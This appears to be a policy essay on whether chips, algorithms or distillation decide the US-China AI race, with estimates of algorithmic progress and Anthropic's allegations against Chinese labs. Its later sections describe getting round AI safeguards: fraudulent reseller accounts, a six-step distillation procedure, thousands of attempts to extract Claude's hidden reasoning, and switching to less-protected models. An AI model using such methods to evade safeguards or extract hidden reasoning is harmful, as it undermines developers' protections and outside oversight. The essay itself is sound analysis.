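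The data centres now under construction should test whether chips are decisive, but other changes are making the result harder to interpret. American labs began policing distillation far more aggressively in September, and a rule restricting the rental of advanced chips abroad took effect in November. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that a complete loss of distillation could alone widen the lag to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, links the same nine months to the combination of export controls, the state of China's own chips and the distillation crackdown. A nine-month lag in 2027 would therefore not prove that chips were decisive.

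Comparing Chinese labs with one another would be more informative. All of them face the crackdown on distillation, but Moonshot also stands to lose the rented chips it used to train Kimi K3. A lab that trains mostly on chips inside China would lose much less compute. If Moonshot falls further behind than such a lab, the chips made the difference. If both slip by about the same amount, Chinese labs owed more of their progress to distillation.

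## Whether better algorithms can replace chips

Huang may be right that most advances in AI came from algorithms, but that alone would not help China. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI set out a test for such claims. An efficiency gain narrows the gap between two labs only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the lab with more:

new gap = old gap × (richer lab's gain ÷ poorer lab's gain)

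Suppose lab A has 1,000 units of compute and lab B has 100.

| What happens | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab has the new method | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Both adopt it and triple their efficiency | 3,000 | 300 | 10 to 1 |
| Only B adopts it | 1,000 | 300 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Both adopt a method that works better in bigger runs: A gains 4 times, B gains 3 times | 4,000 | 300 | 13 to 1 |

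To draw level, B would need methods ten times as good as A's, and it would have to stop A from learning them.

A lab in B's position can invent better methods than its rivals, copy theirs, or distil their models. Epoch AI thinks only invention could put B ahead, although catching up by copying or distillation would make a later leap easier.

### Inventing and copying

A shortage of chips could plausibly encourage invention. A lab with fewer chips has more reason to look for savings, and it risks less by trying new methods. If a new method fails, a lab whose training runs are ten times bigger loses ten times as much, so the largest labs tend to keep to methods they trust. DeepSeek's record fits this argument. Its engineers devised multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model must hold in memory as it writes, and GRPO, a way of training a model by trial and error that takes less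 computing power.

Some figures support Anthropic's reply that inventing better algorithms itself takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. It reports similar proportions for Chinese companies. Richer labs can also pay more for talent. According to Epoch AI, a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI also notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI.

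That record doesn't prove that access to chips led to the ideas. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and trained the largest model in it on eight GPUs in three and a half days. Epoch AI concedes that such inventions may not have needed much compute, but considers it significant that labs with plenty of compute made them.

A method that a lab invents because it is short of chips also has to be kept from rivals if it is to close the gap. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can apply them to far more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of theirs secret, so Chinese labs have to work them out for themselves.

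Research groups often reproduce each other's advances quickly. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed about two weeks. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information about how it worked. The team's version scored 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute.

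If a lab spends 90 per cent of its research compute on experiments to find a recipe and 10 per cent on the final run, a rival that already knew the whole recipe would need only the 10 per cent. Perfect copying could therefore make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Real copying falls well short of that, as the heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI shows. A copier also has to train its own model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap, partly because the richer labs copy too.

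### How fast algorithms improve

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of nearly three times a year. For a while this was the standard figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two estimates from 2025, Amodei's guess of about four times a year and another research group's figure of about three. The three estimates agree well, but they all describe a period that is over or nearly over.

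Later estimates vary much more because researchers count different things. Ho's 2024 figure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates that also include later stages, 3.5 times a year from Parker Whitfill and colleagues and 10 times from Ho in 2026. Gundlach studies a narrower question in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holding the data and model size fixed, and finds gains of about 1.6 times a year.

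Patel and Han (2026) found in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that better data made training 12 times as efficient from 2019 to 2025, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, a gain of about 1.9 times a year. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Any lab in either country could download the recipes and text.

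The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times |
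| Amodei, January 2025 | A guess at the rate at the time | About 4 times |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 times |
| Patel and Han | Public data and methods in small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 times, if the gains multiply |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All stages of training | 3.5 times |
| Ho, 2026 | All stages of training | 10 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

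The rates for catching up may explain why Chinese models trail by less than Alexander's conversion implies. If a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, as Parrack estimates, the Chinese lab could reach the American lab's present level, without adding a chip, in:

ln 3.5 ÷ ln 16 ≈ 0.45 years, or just over five months

If algorithms become 60 times more efficient each year, catching up would take under four months. DeepSeek's researchers put the lag at three to six months. These estimates may agree partly because the efficient models behind a rate like MIRI's probably include Chinese ones that caught up fast. A lab can also only catch up with something that already exists, so the rate is weak evidence about who will reach the next level first.

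### DeepSeek as the test case

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report for V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which many commentators took as the price of a leading model. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export rules. With that many chips, the training would have taken about 57 days.

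The report says the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. If the final run used a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as at OpenAI, the compute alone would have cost about $56 million. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, started from V3. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra reasoning training at $294,000, which has to be added to the cost of V3.

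DeepSeek-V3's training cost was close to the trend for algorithmic progress. IAPS estimated that V3 matched GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. If algorithms become three to four times more efficient each year, the cost should have fallen 7 to 11 times by then, even without better chips.

Amodei reached a similar answer in January 2025 with a newer comparison. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of a year before V3. Amodei expected a year of progress to cut the cost of training to about a quarter, and he thought V3 was worse than the American models by about another factor of two, so a cost of about an eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with what Anthropic spent. Amodei was arguing for export controls and had reason to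 play DeepSeek down, but his figure of four times a year is in line with the others from that time.

R1's efficiency is harder to explain by steady algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1, released four months earlier, took 4 × 10²⁵, or ten times as much. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed would fall only 1.4-fold in four months. Even at MIRI's fastest rate, it would fall only 3.9-fold.

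The guess about o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, about seven months before V3. At MIRI's rates, catching up over seven months would produce a saving of 5 to 11 times, so a tenfold saving is near the top of that range. DeepSeek was also copying something whose value OpenAI had already proved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about ten times more pretraining compute, and that gain went first to OpenAI, a lab with plenty of chips. R1 shows that a Chinese lab can copy a major advance quickly and cheaply, but not that Chinese labs improve their methods faster than American ones.

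### Progress that needed more chips

Gundlach and colleagues mainly wanted to find out where Ho's gains came from. Training became an estimated 22,000 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023. The researchers took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as it had been with LSTMs, the standard design before the Transformer. Generous allowances for better data and other methods raised the total to about 76 times.

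Most of the missing gain seems to depend on the scale of training. When the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers alone gave a gain of about 350 times. The better split between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 multiplied that by 3.7, and smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360 times.

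In a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same set of advances was equivalent to only about 20 times more compute. From that scale up to the budgets of 2023, which were more than a million times larger, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied this gain by roughly 2.3. By Epoch AI's test, that favours labs with more compute. If one lab has ten times the compute of another and both switch from LSTMs to modern Transformers, the gap between them grows to about 23 to 1, measured in the compute an LSTM would need to match their results.

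That was a one-off change, since labs in both countries have used Transformers for years. But the next big advance may also show its benefits only in large runs, and a lab that can't do them might never notice it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method can look unimpressive in small tests and prove very valuable in big ones. They also conclude that limits on compute, including regulation, could slow algorithmic progress. If so, export controls make it harder for Chinese labs to invent new methods as well as to train models, but not to copy methods from others.

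The result is a long extrapolation from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have done in large runs that nobody has tried. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

### Whether a chip lead compounds

Anthropic expects a chip lead to compound as AI systems take over more of the research, and Huang does not. Cunningham and colleagues, a team of economists, start from a standard model of innovation that helps to test the two views:

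yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency = E^λ × A^(−β)

E is the research input (people and compute), and A is the efficiency a lab has reached so far. The exponent λ sets how much faster research goes with more input, and Parrack's exponent of about 0.5 corresponds to λ for compute. β sets how much harder each new improvement is to find. When growth is steady, efficiency is proportional to E^(λ÷β).

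The ratio λ ÷ β also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues put both at about threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1. A lab with 3.5 times its rival's research input would then, in the long run, have algorithms 3.5 times as efficient, provided that neither lab learned from the other. Its lead in effective compute would be 3.5 × 3.5, or about 12 to 1. If the rival's effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rival would be 13 months behind. The reported lag is three to six months, which suggests that copying has so far cancelled most of the compounding.

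AI systems that do research create a feedback loop, in which better algorithms make better AI systems, which then find better algorithms. In this calibration, progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in people or chips, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per point since companies launched coding agents, roughly three-fifths of what is needed.

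A loop below the threshold can still enlarge a lead. At 0.6, the exponent on research input rises from 1 to:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

A lab with 3.5 times the input would then end up with algorithms about 23 times as efficient as its rival's, instead of 3.5 times. That would take years and again assumes that nothing leaks. At full strength, the loop would let the gap grow without limit. The loop is probably getting stronger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

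Tom Davidson of Forethought, which published Parrack's article, uses the name r for the ratio λ ÷ β. Once AI has automated research on its own software, progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is exactly 1, so a small error could change which outcome it implies. One possible source of error is that labs have measured their algorithmic gains while their training runs were growing, and Gundlach found that part of those gains would not have appeared without the growth.

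In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the correction is small and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with three times as much in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the apparent gain is 3.3 times. If the company had tried the new methods at the 2025 scale, the gain would have been 2.5 times. Since r depends on growth rates, the correction lowers it by:

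1 − (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.3) ≈ 0.24

Cutting r by about a quarter would hardly matter if r were 2, but if the uncorrected estimate is 1, the cut would lower r to about 0.75, well below the threshold. These figures are only illustrative, and Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real ones.

For the contest between countries, Parrack's exponent matters as much as r, because it determines how much extra chips speed up research. With an exponent of 0.5, a lab with 3.5 times the compute does research 1.9 times as fast. With 0.25 the figure is 1.4 times, and with 0.75 it is 2.6 times. Nobody knows the right value. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how far researchers' thinking can replace experiments. In their baseline model, labour and compute replace each other easily, but they hardly do so when the model assumes that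 useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest models.

If the first version is right, China's engineers could offset some of the gap in chips while people do most of the research. Once AI systems do most of it, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers. If the second version is right, neither talented people nor AI researchers can make up for missing chips.

### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

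The clearest evidence so far that progress has accelerated came on 22 November, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws predict the opposite, since each further reduction should take more compute than the last.

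The jump looks sharper because of the slow period before it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that OpenAI's gains came mostly from reasoning and other later training. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused compute to grow into. If so, the jump owes more to chips and people than to AI doing research.

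The measurement may also mislead. OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models split text into pieces. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Anthropic's speed-up is open to a similar objection. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist, another LessWrong writer, notes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, as one would expect if Anthropic had merely adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If so, METR overstates AI's contribution when it attributes Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up mostly to help from AI.

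In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a lot changed in the weeks between them.

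Anthropic's own loss curve, published on 4 December, also falls over time. But Kaplan (2026) warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage after pretraining. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would at least account for better algorithms as well as more chips. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who prefers it to a limit on compute alone for that reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

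All of this evidence comes from American companies. If automated research were already compounding their lead, Chinese models should have fallen further behind since February, yet in October DeepSeek's researchers still put the lag at three to six months. The lag may take time to grow, and Chinese labs may be limiting it by copying American models. A lab that kept its best models for internal research would give its rivals much less to copy, and its lead would depend more on its chips.

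The strength of the loop also affects how far a safety delay sets a company back. If the loop is weak, a company that waits 90 days before using a new model for research loses at most about 90 days. If the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, a rival that doesn't wait also works faster afterwards, so the company can fall much more than three months behind.

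## How much distillation helps a country with fewer chips

A lab short of chips can also catch up by distillation. Engineers use that word for two processes, and only one of them is possible without access to the rival model's internals.

### Two meanings of distillation

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. Before each one, it gives every token it could write next a probability. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", a large model might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2. Distillation in the technical sense, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, trains a smaller "student" model to match all the probabilities of this "teacher". The student's error on one token is:

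error = −Σ P(teacher) × ln P(student)

Because the sum runs over every possible token, a single example teaches the student model that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

In policy debates, distillation means training a model on a stronger model's written answers. If the stronger model answers "Canberra", the student trains on only that word, and its error is −ln of the probability it gave that word. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that rivals have to settle for this version because companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the full probabilities.

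A lab that distils a rival's model this way goes through roughly these steps:

1. It trains a base model or downloads one that another developer has published.
2. It collects questions and tasks.
3. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
4. It throws out the wrong and poor answers.
5. It trains its own model to reproduce the rest word by word, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning.
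6. It has the model practise on tasks with checkable answers, which is reinforcement learning.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They could reuse the examples without querying OpenAI's models again.

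### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek published one of the clearest tests in January 2025, with its reasoning model R1 as the teacher and four Qwen models as students. It used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI lists the scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, on MATH, an easier set of competition problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

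| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 still solves most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it does little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of 100 or more on MATH. A single benchmark can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is. Epoch AI classes this as distillation in the technical sense, but DeepSeek trained the smaller models on R1's written answers, so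 a lab that could only buy answers could have trained them the same way.

For a broader measure, Epoch AI looks at Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on its contribution there. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation saves a lab several times the compute but less than ten times. It adds four caveats:

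- Skills get much harder to transfer as the student gets smaller. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities.
- Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers aimed at and worse elsewhere, especially where a task calls for a lot of knowledge.
- The leading labs can keep their best models to themselves or to chosen customers.
- Strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which a lab has to run itself.

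Epoch AI thinks distillation does more to narrow the gap than inventing or copying methods does. Richer labs distil their own models too, but they first have to pay to train the original models.

The distillation step itself needs very little computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP for each parameter and each token. One pass through DeepSeek's 4 billion tokens with the largest student would take:

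6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about a five-thousandth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for R1. The stages that take the most compute are the student's pretraining, the teacher's training and any reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, since extracting capabilities at scale takes advanced chips. This is true of the stages around distillation, but a lab with very few chips could still train on billions of tokens of a rival's answers.

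### Why some practitioners think it matters less now

Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A lab that has never trained a model for some skill can gain a lot from a strong model's answers, while one that already has a good training process gains much less. Sometimes a teacher model's answers make the student model worse. Reinforcement learning limits the benefit further, because a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's text, and generating those attempts uses most of the compute in that stage.

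By mid-2026 he thought distillation was losing importance. In *How distillation is used today*, he says it is a way to start a model off in a new field, such as research-level physics, before a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that teams building open models have struggled to switch to the strongest ones. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by someone at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar argument and adds that labs distil largely because it is much cheaper than paying human experts to write examples, and that China has plenty of experts who could write them. Both writers work at organisations that distil other developers' models, so they know the practice well but also have an interest in defending it.

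Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has since described uses that go beyond a head start. It reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build the environments that train its Qwen models, that Zhipu AI had Claude write tasks and judge the answers of Zhipu's models, and that SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Lambert had dismissed earlier examples of this kind as too few to matter. These uses are research labour more than distillation, and they give a Chinese lab the benefit of chips in someone else's data centre.

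### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says that Chinese labs reach it through resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic made its accusations in three rounds, in February, in a June letter to senators, whose details Lawfare reports, and in September:

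| Lab | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Not given |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | September | Over 23 million | May to July |
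| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | September | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | September | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company. Anthropic didn't give counts for either.

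Epoch AI estimates from the February figure that MiniMax's exchanges came to roughly 100 billion tokens (ten million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each), 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and put the total for MiniMax and Moonshot at 150 to 400 billion, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but he considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. The September figures weaken his judgement about DeepSeek, which averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day during the two weeks in July.

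These counts are good evidence of access on a huge scale, but weaker evidence of what the labs gained. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account metadata that matched particular staff and, in MiniMax's case, the timing of its product plans. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and it competes with the firms it accuses. Some exchanges may never have become training data. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot saved at least some of the results. Anthropic says it found in its own experiments that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were.

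Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to this kind of training. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of models' favourite words and phrases suggesting that DeepSeek switched from learning from OpenAI's models to learning from Google's Gemini, but is unsure how much weight to give the analysis.

The US government has backed the accusations. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mainly Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation, but conceded that they couldn't reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and said they had extracted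 billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies made a much stronger claim than Lambert's, calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The accused firms have said little. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and in June Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the state newspaper Global Times. The fullest reply came from China's commerce ministry. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that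 American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. American companies do distil their own models, but Anthropic's complaint is about fraud and breach of its terms of service, which the ministry's point about technique doesn't address.

### What Chinese documents show

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The review doesn't depend on American companies' logs. It found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data. Beijing encourages distillation, partly to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but the documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

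The documents show how common distillation is, but not how much of the gap it closed. In the examples Reuters describes, researchers used OpenAI models that were no longer the newest by 2026, such as GPT-4o and o1, often to teach small models particular skills. The examples don't show how Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's latest models were trained. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

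Military work sometimes needs only a small model. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found Chinese military researchers distilling American models into specialised systems that run locally on modest computers. Epoch AI thinks distillation saves much more computing power for narrow skills than for broad ability, so a national lead in chips offers little protection against uses like these.

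### How many months it is worth

Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gave the most direct estimate in July. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying that the American lead was six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 without distillation, which makes distillation worth roughly six to nine months. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly expected a complete loss of distillation to widen the lag from between three and six months to nine months, a difference of three to six months. The two ranges meet at six months, even though Anthropic has a reason to make the effect look large and the DeepSeek estimate came from internal discussions.

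The earlier formula can turn these months into compute. If China's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, m months are worth g^(m ÷ 12):

| Months gained | If g is 3.2 | If g is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times the compute | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 9 | 2.4 times | 5.6 times |

Epoch AI's several-fold saving fits the upper part of this table, so distillation could explain much of why analysts report a shorter lag than Alexander's conversion predicts.

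### What this does to a lead in chips

As long as American companies sell access to their models, a lead in chips keeps them ahead for less time, because each answer a Chinese lab collects saves it computing. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone, and thinks it is far easier to get into a banned service than to smuggle in tens of thousands of GPUs and set them up. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period. Moonshot's users thought they were getting answers from its own Kimi models.

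Distillation also leaves Chinese labs dependent on their rivals. The Shanghai researchers warned in their 2024 paper that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The practice also exposes secrets. In requests that Chinese labs relayed, Anthropic found surveillance data from cameras outside Chinese military facilities and live passwords for a Russian government database.

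People who want a longer lead before slowing down can argue from this that blocking distillation would add months to that lead without any new chip rule. But the gain might not last. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, hurting independent labs most and big technology companies with plenty of their own data least.

Supporters of slowing down now can argue that Chinese labs would slow too, but the strength of this argument depends on the kind of slowdown. If a company stopped training but kept selling its best model, Chinese labs would run out of material only after they had finished learning from that model. A lab that relies on distillation also won't necessarily stay behind. Lambert points out that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model once outperformed the larger Opus line, partly because Anthropic had distilled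 Opus into it so well.

### How countermeasures affect safety

Distillation is a safety problem because Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it. Anthropic says that a model distilled from a leading one can help its users gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the exchanges collected to train it contain little about either subject. The distilled model's developer would have to choose to add its own safeguards.

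Safeguards can also protect a lead. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up after Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse degraded the attempts. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is a single case, and Anthropic is describing its own product, but it counts against the idea that safety work always shrinks a company's lead. It also means that a careful company can't stop the copying alone, since distillers move on to the least protected model.

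Other countermeasures make it harder for outsiders to check a model's safety. A model's written reasoning is especially useful for training a student model, so companies now hide or summarise it. Some prominent early research on reasoning models drew on the reasoning that Google's Gemini showed to users, but Google later hid it, probably for fear of distillation. Claude gives users a summary, and its newest versions prevent new customers from editing the conversation that comes before the hidden reasoning. Developers can still read the full reasoning and look for signs of bad behaviour, but outside researchers can't. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully protect it either, since one lab tested more than 12,000 ways of making Claude reveal it and a few worked.

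Stricter identity checks help stop criminals as well as distillers. Anthropic concluded from several cases of worrying biological research that software can't reliably judge a scientist's intentions from their questions alone, and that the company would have to verify who its users are. In February it tightened checks on student accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes distillers had exploited most. Independent researchers without a large institution behind them are likely to use the same routes to reach the models.

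Withholding a model seems to be the most effective defense against distillation. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which it sells to the public. When it released a new public model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that holds a model back for three months of testing therefore also delays copying by about three months, which offsets some of the lead it loses by waiting. It gives up sales while it waits, and Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling access to its models soon. If the company uses the model for its own research during that time, it could also pull further ahead with a system that very few outsiders have been able to examine.

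## Open-weight models and the use of AI across an economy

Many of the Chinese labs that learn from American models publish the weights of their own models, so companies anywhere can run them on whatever chips they have. When a nearly equal model is free to download, having the best one is a smaller advantage. A country may gain more by running more copies than its rivals, or by finding more useful work for them.

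### Ten times as many AI workers

In an influential 2025 commentary for RAND, Lennart Heim argued that it matters how many AI systems a country can run. He granted that China could match individual American models, but he compared AI systems to "virtual employees" whose number depends directly on compute. With about ten times China's compute, the United States could put about ten times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. Their work would raise productivity and speed up innovation, so the advantage would compound. Heim wanted Washington to enforce its export controls faster and put American chips to use across the economy, instead of hoping to stop China from ever matching an American model.

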